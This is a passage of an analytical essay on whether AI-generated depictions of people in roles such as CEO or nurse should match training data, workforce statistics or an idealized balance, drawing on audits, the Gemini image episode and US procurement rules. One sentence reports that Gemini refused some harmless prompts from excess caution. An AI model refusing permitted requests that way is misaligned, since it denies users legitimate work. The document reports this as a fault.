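# Descriptive and aspirational representation: what AI outputs should be calibrated to

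## The question and its three possible answers

People who ask a generative AI system for a story about a nurse or a picture of a CEO rarely specify a gender, age or ethnicity. The system has to supply these details, and over many requests its choices form a distribution. Researchers can measure that distribution fairly easily, but it is harder to decide what it should match, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about this. Some favour descriptive representation, which means depicting groups in the proportions in which they occur, either in the world or in the system's training data. Others favour aspirational representation, which means depicting groups in the proportions that an ideal calls for, whatever the present proportions are.

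Measurement alone does not settle what AI outputs should be calibrated to, as a small experiment shows. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create a CEO in the United States 30 times each, without specifying a gender. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents, and a rule that gave each gender an equal share would put them at 50%.

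All of these figures are lower than what the models produced, so a critic could use any of them to report too many women. The size of the excess depends heavily on which figure the critic chooses. The model with the fewest women is 44 percentage points above the workforce figure but only 27 above an equal split. Someone who wants fiction to make up for a long history of male bosses could set the target at 80% or 90% and call much the same outputs a success. A model that produced 40% women would have too many by the workforce figure but too few by the population figure.

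How far outputs are from the actual workforce also depends on the role. If a model portrays every nurse and every engineer as a woman, the nurses closely match the actual workforce and the engineers are very far from it, though both are equally far from the general population. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in their American outputs.

Image generators, by contrast, depict mostly men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that across five occupations, open image models drew men in 84.5% of pictures and OpenAI's GPT-image-1 did so in 68.5%, though the latter figure rests on only 100 images. A rule such as "show more women" would bring these image models closer to balance but push the text models further from it, so developers need to tune toward a specific target.

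### References and targets

Suppose someone runs one prompt many times. The output distribution, q, gives the share q(a) of each group a among the people who appear in the outputs. A reference distribution records the make-up of some population or dataset, such as a census or a workforce survey. A target distribution, P\*, is what outputs ought to match for a stated use. To score a system against a target, an auditor computes a distance d(q, P\*), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and increases as they diverge.

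A reference becomes a target only when someone gives a reason for treating it as one. A labour survey can establish that 33.0% of chief executives are women, but not what share of imaginary chief executives should be. A more sophisticated distance measure does not help either, since every such measure needs P\* as an input.

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) leave this choice to the user. Their system, built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, lets the user pick an equal split, the proportions of a region, or a custom mix as the target. A language model then turns a prompt for a doctor into variants such as "a doctor with dark skin", so that the images together match the target. The system also has a "demographically neutral" setting, which uses no outside statistics. That setting still needs a target, which is an equal split by default.

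The main candidates for P\* are these:

- Training-data statistics. The target is each group's share among the depictions of the role in the text or images that the model learned from. If women were 20% of the CEOs in the training pictures, they should be 20% of the CEOs in the output.
- Real-world statistics. The target is each group's share among the people who actually hold the role, at a stated place and time. For American CEOs today that means 33.0% women.
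- An idealized balance. The target is the share that some ideal calls for, whatever the data and the workforce look like. An equal split is the simplest version.

The 49.8% figure comes from a real-world record, but not a record of chief executives. Applying it to imaginary CEOs means asking that the role look like the public. That is an ideal, which Zheng and colleagues defend, so the figure belongs with the idealized balances. Matching the public hardly differs from an equal split for gender, but it differs much more for ethnicity. The American census figures that Zheng and colleagues use have eight categories, so an equal split gives each of them 12.5%, whereas White non-Hispanic people are 57.8% of the population and Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.19%.

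One can also set no target and report only how concentrated the outputs are. This helps to spot a system that only ever draws one kind of person, but a developer can't use it to decide when the outputs are varied enough.

### One character and many

When a prompt asks for an invented CEO, the character's gender cannot be wrong, because there is no real person to check it against. Zheng and colleagues accept that no single generation is an error. For the same reason, the usual tools of algorithmic fairness can't be applied. Equalized odds, for instance, a standard criterion for software that makes decisions about people, compares error rates across groups, so it requires real people who already belong to those groups and outcomes that really happened. Zheng and colleagues examined thirteen such criteria and found none that provides a target for invented characters.

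Chance is a poor explanation of the pattern across many characters. A process that made half of its CEOs women would produce 23 or more women in 30 tries (the 77% result) less than three times in a thousand, and 30 out of 30 about once in a billion. The pattern is therefore a property of the system that someone can assess, though not necessarily a fault, and it may have effects that no single story has. A reader learns almost nothing about engineers from one male engineer in a story, but might well draw a conclusion about them if every engineer they meet is male. Researchers use the term "representational harm" for harm that comes from how a group appears or from its absence, as distinct from the harm of denying its members a job or a loan. Zheng and colleagues caution that distance from a target is not in itself harm, and that showing harm would take evidence about who sees the outputs,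 how the damage happens and how large it is.

### Prompts that the record settles

Some prompts are fact-bound, meaning that the facts determine the target. A request for a picture of medieval popes has a right answer about gender, and so does a question about which sex has the higher employment rate. An open prompt names a role or a setting and leaves the person's traits to the system. The best-known public dispute over diversity in AI images came from a system that treated fact-bound prompts as open.

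In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon showed that it would draw racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War, and within three weeks of the launch Google had paused the generation of images of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators. Because its users live all over the world, Google also wanted prompts for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people. It did not want a range for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in particular historical or cultural settings, but the tuning failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Separately, the model became far more cautious than Google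 intended and refused some harmless prompts.

On this account, the policy for open prompts was sound, and its only fault was that it also took effect where it did not belong. That seems right but incomplete, because "a range of people" only loosely describes a target. Outputs matched to a workforce survey, a world census or an equal split would all show a range of people, and Raghavan did not choose between them.

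He also did not describe the mechanism. OpenAI's image generator at the time, DALL-E 3, used a plausible one, expanding short prompts into longer ones before drawing. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, found that it turned "a group of rich people" into a description that began "a diverse group". The words "a group of" seemed to trigger this, since "rich people" alone did not. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who looked white, male and young. A filter that depends on wording in this way will miss many open prompts, and it may well alter prompts about historical groups whose members are known. Meta's image generator, like Gemini, produced racially diverse Founding Fathers.

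In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much prompting for diversity reduces the factual accuracy of generated images. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, each listing a historical event, a type of participant, and the racial or gender groups involved. They drafted and labelled the cases using a language model and Wikipedia, and two volunteers who checked 130 of them found about 93% correct. DALL-E 3 and an older Stable Diffusion model then generated images of the participants, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". Adding a phrase lowered factual accuracy by 11.03%, averaged over two such phrases.

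The models were not very accurate even without a diversity phrase in the prompt. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% on which racial groups took part, and between 56% and 57% when a diversity phrase was added. When Wan and colleagues kept the phrase but also had a language model add relevant facts from Wikipedia to the prompt, the score rose to about 69%, higher than with no added phrase. So even in 2024, the loss of accuracy seemed to come from a crude method rather than from diversity itself.

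Newer work supports this. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested image models on 20 open prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", and 40 with a fixed gender or race, such as "pope" and "samurai". Nearly all the models got the fixed traits right but showed too little variety on the open prompts. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the most variety but more mistakes on fixed traits. The best results came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 combined with a language model that first worked out which traits each prompt left open and added suitable ones to the prompt. This improved variety without reducing accuracy.

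The problem is now with open prompts. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) covers 3,200 images that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 made from neutral prompts, and more than 96% of the people in them counted as white. Two years after Gemini showed diverse groups of people where the facts allowed no diversity, Google's image model showed hardly any diversity even where nothing ruled it out.

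There is also a mathematical reason to keep the two sorts of prompt apart. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, considered questions with k possible answers, one of them correct. If a system is right a fraction a of the time, then the evenness of its answers across groups (their entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1) cannot exceed

g(a) = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k.

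A system that is always right scores 0 for evenness. With two options, a system that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47, and only a system that does no better than guessing can score a perfect 1. Accuracy and evenness therefore conflict, but only when both are required on the same question. Huang and colleagues avoid the conflict by asking for accuracy on 19 American statistics and for evenness in invented scenes, such as a supermarket guard judging which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. Their evenness score is highest for an equal split, which builds an idealized balance into the metric. They defend this by arguing that group statistics should not carry over to individuals.

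The boundary between fact-bound and open prompts is blurry in places. Friedrich and colleagues treat "president of the United States" as male, which fits everyone who has held the office but not a president in a novel set in 2060. Baum and Villasenor think realistic street scenes of Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the ethnic mix of those cities, although such a prompt doesn't mention ethnicity. Sometimes the record is itself a guess. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, tested three image models on prompts such as a person listening to music in the 18th century, and found that the people in the pictures did not fit plausible demographics for the period. They used a language model to estimate what was plausible. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) argues that facts about the past are seldom straightforward, so a strict opposition between diversity and factuality is too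 restrictive. These are fair points about edge cases, but a request for "a CEO" is not an edge case.

### What fairness tests leave unsaid

The benchmarks researchers use mostly do not settle what open prompts should produce. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) sorts fairness tests for language models by the kind of content they examine. Descriptive benchmarks test knowledge of the world as it is, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. ("Descriptive" here names a type of test, not a preference for descriptive representation.) Normative benchmarks test judgments about the world as it should be and depend on a stated value, such as that two loan applicants who differ only in race should get the same answer. Correlation benchmarks record associations, such as how a model completes "The woman worked as", without specifying in the prompt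 whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 benchmarks, a few of which had several parts, and found that 23 of the 40 components were of the correlation kind. Researchers have even applied different standards to the same unfinished sentence. One team counted any difference between the jobs a model gave to women and to men as a disparity, while another looked for differences larger than those in society. A model that exactly reproduced the existing labour market would fail the first test and pass the second.

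Mixing up the kinds causes errors in text, as it did in pictures. Wang and colleagues took questions with factual answers and added standard debiasing instructions, which tell a model to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. Models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was.

Wang and colleagues class creative storytelling as a correlation task. They offer no benchmark for such tasks, which they consider too underspecified, and suggest letting the user decide. Google Translate did something like this when it translated a Turkish sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This works well for a translator, which can show both versions. But someone who asks for a short story about a CEO wants one CEO, and would soon tire of having to specify the details first, so a default is hard to avoid.

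The dispute therefore covers fewer prompts than the Gemini affair might suggest. If a user asks for German soldiers of 1943, the output should match the historical record. If a user asks for a realistic sample of the American workforce, that purpose makes the workforce survey the target. Zheng and colleagues exclude both historical reconstruction and workforce simulation from their analysis. The hard case is a plain request for a CEO or a nurse with no such purpose, where the system must depict somebody and no record determines who it should be.

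## Training-data statistics as the target

Developers train a generative model to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text or images. People who want outputs to match the training data also judge the model by how well it does this, and regard any correction as an editorial choice. Their view combines a factual premise, that an uncorrected model mirrors its data, with a normative one, that departing from the data needs justification but matching it does not.

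Few researchers hold this view in full. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed the goals of fairness work on image generators and found three: representing groups equally, matching their real-world shares, and producing images of equal quality for every group. They use training data as a standard of comparison only in their definition of bias amplification. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, call the choice of a reference distribution a main challenge for their metric, and suggest official statistics or a deliberately balanced face dataset. There is still a serious argument for leaving learned patterns alone, which researchers first debated over an older technology.

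### The dispute over word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a point in a space of about 300 dimensions, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that it was also roughly the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker" in an embedding built from Google News text. They worried that a search engine using the embedding would rank John's page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name.

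Their remedy was geometric. They located the direction along which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ, and removed it from every word that has no gender by definition:

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

Here w is the word's vector and w_B is its component along the gender direction. A further step adjusted pairs such as "he" and "she" so that "nurse" was equally far from both, while "father" kept its male association. Crowd-workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before these changes and 6% afterward. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

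Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the objection that embeddings only reflect society, and that people should debias society instead. They answered that machine learning should at least not amplify society's biases. They accepted that the biased associations in embeddings could be useful statistics in some applications, but advised erring on the side of neutrality.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, studied the same phenomenon by comparing a word embedding built from 840 billion words of web text with results from the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from their reaction times. The embedding reproduced every association they tested. Some were prejudices about race or gender, and some were harmless, such as finding flowers more pleasant than insects. Others were accurate.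 For 50 occupation words, the strength of each word's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of that job in the United States.

In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post about a draft of the paper on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), Narayanan argued that algorithms have no good way of telling prejudice from fact, so "debiasing" an embedding necessarily damages meaning. He would leave the representation intact and control how a system acts on it, much as people learn not to act on their implicit biases. The published paper is milder, calling the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues complementary and recommending explicit rules for acceptable behaviour.

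In the comments under the post, Hal Daumé III questioned whether maleness is part of the meaning of "doctor" or only correlates with it. Bryson replied that a term's meaning is just the expectations people have for its use. Even if she is right, a reader who expects a male doctor can easily follow a story about a female one, so it's hard to see what meaning the story loses.

Narayanan's practical advice has held up better than the geometric remedy. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) reports that after debiasing, stereotyped words still cluster together, and a word's vector still predicts which gender it leaned towards before. The method had mostly hidden the association. The steady test scores are therefore less reassuring, since they may have held steady because much of the information was still there.

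But his advice doesn't support matching outputs to the data. He wanted to keep the learned associations and govern the behaviour, and choosing whether to depict a man or a woman when a user asks for a CEO is behaviour. A developer who follows this advice still needs a target for the model's outputs.

### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the world

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew a distinction that helps here. For any statement S, they define two properties of an AI system:

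- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

An honest system can still state falsehoods if it is mistaken. A picture of an imaginary CEO is not a statement, so the distinction between honesty and truthfulness applies to it only by analogy. Matching what the model learned resembles honesty, while matching the actual workforce resembles truthfulness. The analogy gives some appeal to the view that outputs should match the training data, since an honest speaker at least conceals nothing.

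Using training-data statistics as the target also leaves a loophole, because a developer can change the data to get the outputs it wants. Evans and colleagues point out a similar problem with honesty rules, which a system can satisfy by changing its beliefs instead of its statements, and they note that a developer could bring this about on purpose. In the same way, a company that wants 90% of the CEOs in its model's images to be women can fill the training set with pictures of female CEOs, and the model will then score perfectly on fidelity. The standard was meant to separate a model's natural output from somebody's editing, but it can't do that when the training data itself has been edited.

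Faithfulness to training is also ambiguous, because training produces both a model's knowledge of the workforce and its habits of depiction, and the two can conflict. Tests by Wang and colleagues showed that language models can often correctly identify which sex is overrepresented in an occupation, but the same model may write nearly all its CEOs as women.

### From the data to the output

The factual premise is roughly right about the basic training objective. Suppose that 70% of the relevant examples show men, and that the model assigns a probability q to a man. Its average penalty under the usual objective is

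−[0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)],

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Users see samples, however, and a system can alter the probabilities before it samples. If it always gives the likeliest output, it shows 100% men. A setting called temperature has a gentler effect: the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At T = 0.5 this squares them, so the share of men becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The original 70% survives only at T = 1.

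Sharpening favours the single most likely option, which may not belong to the most likely group. A language model often settles a character's gender by choosing a first name. Suppose, as an invented example, that seven men's names have a probability of 10% each and one woman's name has 30%. At T = 0.5, the share of women rises from 30% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.07), or about 56%, and a system that always picks the most likely name writes only women. Mostly male data could therefore produce mostly female characters without anyone intending it.

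Image generators have a different mechanism, called guidance. Models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference. In an idealized version, the share of group a becomes proportional to

p(a) × [p(a | prompt) / p(a)]^s,

where p(a) is the group's share among people in all the pictures and s is the strength of the guidance. If men are half of all people but 70% of CEOs, then s = 2 gives 84% men again. Real systems follow this formula only loosely, so the size of the effect is an empirical matter. Smith and colleagues attribute sharpening to the training objective itself, which seems unlikely to be the main cause, because a perfect score on that objective requires matching the data. Guidance, sampling settings and imperfect training are more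 plausible.

Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and on human ratings. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a standard form of it, training ideally multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their ratings and β sets how strongly the developer penalizes drift from the original model. Multiplying the odds by nine raises the share of characters who are women from 30% to about 80%. If β is small, a slight but consistent preference among raters could cause this shift, even if the preference is not about gender but for something that tends to accompany female characters.

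### How much models amplify their data

Early audits compared generated images with workforce statistics. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and another model, CLIP, to classify them. CLIP classified every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female. It classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the American workforce. This comparison can't show whether the model exaggerated disparities in its training data or the data already exaggerated those in the workforce.

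Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with its actual training data, a public collection of web images and captions called LAION. Like Bianchi's team and another early audit, by Luccioni and colleagues, they used prompts that name an occupation and no gender. They generated 500 images for each of four prompts in 62 occupations, and sampled 500 training images per occupation. If G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images, amplification is

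A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

which is positive when the generated images are further from an even split. The average was 12.57 percentage points, but it shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
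| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure flatters the model a little, since many captions specify the gender outright. For captions that don't, it was 2.05.

Much of the apparent amplification came from the way people write captions. They mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions indicated gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. At those rates, in a set of 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of them women, about 6 women and 56 men would have captions without gender words. Women would then be 20% of all the pictures but only 10% of those with captions that resemble a neutral prompt. For engineers, women were 25% of the training images overall, 10% of those with captions without gender words, and 10% of the images the model generated. Smith and colleagues still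 cite the drop from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, but they leave out the comparison with captions without gender words, which shows no amplification.

This means much of the factual premise still holds, at least for an early image model, but it undermines the idea that the data supply a target without anyone choosing one. Women are 25% of engineers in LAION, 40% where the caption mentions gender and 10% where it does not, and all three are training-data statistics. For a prompt that doesn't mention gender, the natural choice is the captions that don't mention it either, which makes the target 10%. That figure is low partly because caption writers are more likely to mention gender when the engineer is a woman. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same problem in text, where "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a simple count would make nursing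 look like a man's job.

Small changes in a prompt's wording matter as well. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which examines how sampling settings affect the gender of the lawyers Stable Diffusion generates, measures only changes between settings because the baseline in LAION is so difficult to estimate, even though LAION is public. When a model's training data is secret, outsiders can't check at all how faithfully its outputs match that data.

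### What language models now do by default

Recent language models seem to mirror their training data much less closely. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a named character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of the characters. They made up at least 80% in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested on American CEOs also skew toward women.

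For all ten models, the ranking of occupations from most male to most female matched people's ratings of how male each job seems more closely than it matched the workforce. One plausible explanation is that the original training produced this order and later training shifted every occupation towards women. Chen and colleagues also suspect later training. They point to GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of such methods and gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. This is weak evidence, because GPT-2 XL also differs from its successors in size and data. A better test would compare the same model before and after its later training.

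Ethnicity is even harder to explain as models mirroring their training data. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares workers invented by four language models with American labour statistics in 41 occupations. On average, White workers were about 31 percentage points below their real share and Black workers 9 below, while Hispanic workers were 17 above and Asian workers 12 above. Among housekeepers, Hispanic workers were about 48 points above their real share. Yet the recent image generators in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* drew almost exclusively White people. Text and image models learn from different data, but it seems unlikely that the web's text underrepresents White workers that much while its images show hardly anyone else.

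### Whose choices the data record

A model whose outputs perfectly matched its training data would show who gets photographed and written about, which differs from who exists. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that people mention heads more often than kidneys, but kidneys are not rarer than heads. Fame distorts depictions of jobs in a similar way. When Seshadri and colleagues looked for the training images closest to a neutral prompt for "president", they found mainly world leaders, often American ones, although many other captions concerned presidents of companies and associations.

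The proportions in the data are not anyone's considered ideal either. No one decided that 10% of engineers in pictures with neutral captions should be women. A defender could count this as a virtue, because nobody imposed the proportions, and that argument has some force against heavy-handed corrections. But developers decide which collection to use and how to filter it, and a company that knows what its data will produce and can change it is also making a decision when it leaves it alone. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had extra training on a subset of LAION selected for image quality, and OpenAI filtered and rebalanced the data for DALL-E.

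The position is most convincing as a worry about who makes these decisions. Bryson (2016), in a blog post responding to Bolukbasi and colleagues, asked whether people want technology companies to set new norms for language, and whether the law would regulate such interventions. Editors, academics and bodies such as the Académie française have long influenced usage deliberately, but Bryson was troubled that debiasing would change culture subliminally.

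Disclosure answers much of this worry without requiring outputs to match the data. A developer could publish the distribution of its model's outputs for common open prompts before later training, after it, and with any hidden rewriting of prompts. Estimates of training-data shares, where available, would also help, mainly to identify which stage produced a skew. If the share of women among the CEOs in a model's outputs rose from 30% to 80% during later training, users and critics could see where the change happened and ask the company to defend it, or to defend the original 30%.

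## Real-world statistics as the target

A developer who rejects the training data as a target can look instead to the world that the data describe so unevenly. On this view, if women are 33% of American chief executives, they should be 33% of the American chief executives that an AI system invents. The argument has three premises:

1. When a system depicts a role again and again, the depictions convey what people in that role are like.
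2. A system should not convey falsehoods unless a user asks for them.
3. The true make-up of a role is the one that statistics record.

So outputs for open prompts should match the statistics by default, and users who want something else can ask for it.

A more practical argument for using real-world statistics is that anyone can compare a system's outputs with a published workforce table. A developer that has promised to follow the table therefore can't quietly substitute its own opinion about how many CEOs should be women. This argument doesn't depend on pictures conveying anything, so it could hold even if the first argument fails.

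Researchers often assume that AI outputs should match real-world statistics. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, reviewed audits of image generators and found that some treat labour or demographic statistics as the correct answer and any departure from them as bias. Some of these audits used US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, and one used figures from American and European societies of anaesthesiologists. Auditors rarely justify their choice of standard, whichever one they use.

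Critics of diversity tuning put the case more bluntly after Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers. Econlib's *An AI bot hallucinating about DEI* presents the soldiers as an example of "the danger of artificial diversity", and Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America* ridicules similar pictures of Vikings and 17th-century French scientists. These prompts concern historical facts, so one can share the complaint without holding any view about how AI should depict CEOs. Wolfe (2024), in *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus*, extended the complaint to "historical and hypothetical events", which includes invented people. *What an embarrassment, Google*, from the investment newsletter Mauldin Economics, comes closest to the full accuracy argument. It objects that Google trained Gemini to oppose stereotypes "even if those stereotypes are true". But the accuracy argument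 would still make a third of the CEOs women, since a stereotype can be true of most CEOs without being true of all of them.

### Executive Order 14319

Some critics of Gemini, including a writer at the libertarian magazine Reason, did not want the government "getting heavy-handed about AI bias". The Trump administration's Executive Order 14319, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), has since told federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Under "ideological neutrality", they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless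 the user prompts them or can readily find them.

The truth-seeking principle clearly covers a question about how many CEOs are women, but it has little bearing on a request for a story about a CEO. The neutrality principle isn't limited to factual questions. The order's opening section counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, so a developer who deliberately tuned a model to portray half of CEOs as women might well violate that principle. The order still lets vendors comply by disclosing such judgments in a model's specifications or standing instructions.

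The order does not set a target for open prompts, though. If an accident of later training led a model to portray nearly all CEOs as women, the model would arguably comply because nobody intended the result. Yet its output would be much further from the actual workforce than a deliberate equal split would be. The order's complaints about images of popes, Vikings and Founding Fathers also fit awkwardly with its definition of the models it covers, which are those that generate natural-language responses.

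The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models include both of the order's principles. Agencies should apply the guidance to image generators "where practicable". The memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Its neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", although David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had described DEI as the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

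A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) comes closer to addressing open prompts. It requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", and a test for demographic bias could easily involve asking a model to depict a nurse many times. But the clause doesn't specify a distribution to compare the nurses' demographics with, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which distribution the tester chose.

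The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has instead dropped its ban on embedding ideological judgments after criticism from industry, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual prompts accurately, though the government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that formal rulemaking will follow. A Pentagon memo dated the next day makes compliance with both of the order's principles mandatory and gives military departments adaptable contract templates, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Whether federal rules apply to how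 a model portrays an invented CEO may therefore depend on which agency is buying it.

### What users prefer

Richter and colleagues also surveyed 719 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity, and had each estimate 15 proportions. Six were the shares of men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. ("Kindergartner" evidently meant a teacher, since participants thought 79% were women.) The other nine, such as the share of people with depression, were included to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images for one of the six categories, assigned at random. Each image showed ten people, with the number of women ranging from none to ten across the images, and participants indicated which mix they found appropriate.

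Average preferences tracked average beliefs about reality. In every category, people preferred a gender mix well away from an equal split, in the direction they believed to be true. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the preferred and believed shares did not differ significantly. Women answered much as men did, and participants with low scores on a sexism scale answered much like those with high scores. In the regressions, a belief that a category had 10 percentage points more men was associated with a preference for 4.5 to 7 points more men in the images, depending on the other variables in the model.

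Individual answers were more varied. Across all categories, 26% of participants chose exactly the share they had given as real, 5% chose parity, and 12% wanted the dominant gender to be in the minority. Another 14% wanted only the dominant gender, even though they believed the real group was mixed. Most of the rest wanted a majority somewhat smaller or larger than the one they believed in. The pattern also differed between occupations:

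| Preferred share of the dominant gender | CEO (men) | Firefighter (men) | Nurse (women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as believed real | 18% | 32% | 26% |
| A smaller majority | 43% | 14% | 29% |
| A larger majority | 12% | 37% | 18% |
| An equal split | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| A minority | 16% | 10% | 12% |
| Left out of the analysis | 6% | 3% | 6% |

For CEOs, 64% of participants wanted fewer men than they believed there were, and 12% wanted more. Richter and colleagues suggest that some of the near misses came from people who meant to give an exact match but had forgotten their earlier answer, since two-thirds of the near misses were off by exactly 10 points. That is plausible, but forgetting should produce similar numbers of errors in both directions, and for CEOs the split was 43 to 12.

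On average, participants thought that 80% of CEOs were men and preferred about 66%. Their preferred share of women, about 34%, is almost exactly the actual share among American chief executives. A system that matched the workforce would therefore suit these participants quite well, but only because they underestimated how many CEOs are women and wanted more than they thought there were. If they learned the real figure, some might still prefer it, and others might prefer a share closer to parity.

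Richter and colleagues caution that they tested only gender and that users' preferences do not settle what is ethically right. They think designers may put an ideal ahead of what users expect, but should be open about doing so. This seems right, though I would ask for the same openness about every target, because a developer who adopts the workforce figures has also made a value judgment.

### Whether invented characters can mislead

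The accuracy argument holds that the wrong proportions convey something false, so a preference is not enough to support it. A novelist who makes a CEO a woman has not lied, and it is hard to see why a system that does the same would have. The second premise also allows falsehoods that the user requests, and someone who asks for a story has asked for invention. A defender can reply that the user wanted an invented person in a realistic labour market. Readers of realistic fiction expect the background to resemble the real world, and a series of stories in which every engineer is a woman could leave a false impression without containing a false sentence.

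This reply works well against extreme skews but poorly against moderate ones. If a system depicts every CEO as a woman, a user who asks for three CEOs gets a result that would occur less than 4% of the time if a third were women. But a user would need to see more than 60 CEOs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that produces 50% women from one that produces 33% with a conventional statistical test, and few people will ever ask for that many. Even a system that matched the one-third figure exactly would show only men to about 30% of the users who ask for three. Images that spread online could add up to a much larger sample, so the worry remains. Whether and how much depictions change beliefs is an empirical question that matters equally to the case for an ideal.

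Viewers may not read pictures as a sample. Richter and colleagues think that the participants who wanted only the dominant gender were looking for a typical example of the role. Such a viewer learns from pictures what a typical nurse looks like, so matching the real proportions would not teach them those proportions.

Huang and colleagues proved that a system's accuracy limits how evenly its answers can fall across groups, but this limit applies only when both scores come from the same questions. Their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o illustrate this. On factual questions about gender, the model was right 95.6% of the time, which limits evenness to 0.26, and it scored 0.03. In invented scenes, its choices agreed with the statistics only 54% of the time, close to guessing, so the limit was about 0.99, and it scored 0.97. The same model was accurate about the facts and nearly even in its choices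 among invented people, so a developer does not have to give up true answers about CEOs to depict them in other proportions.

### Choosing among true statistics

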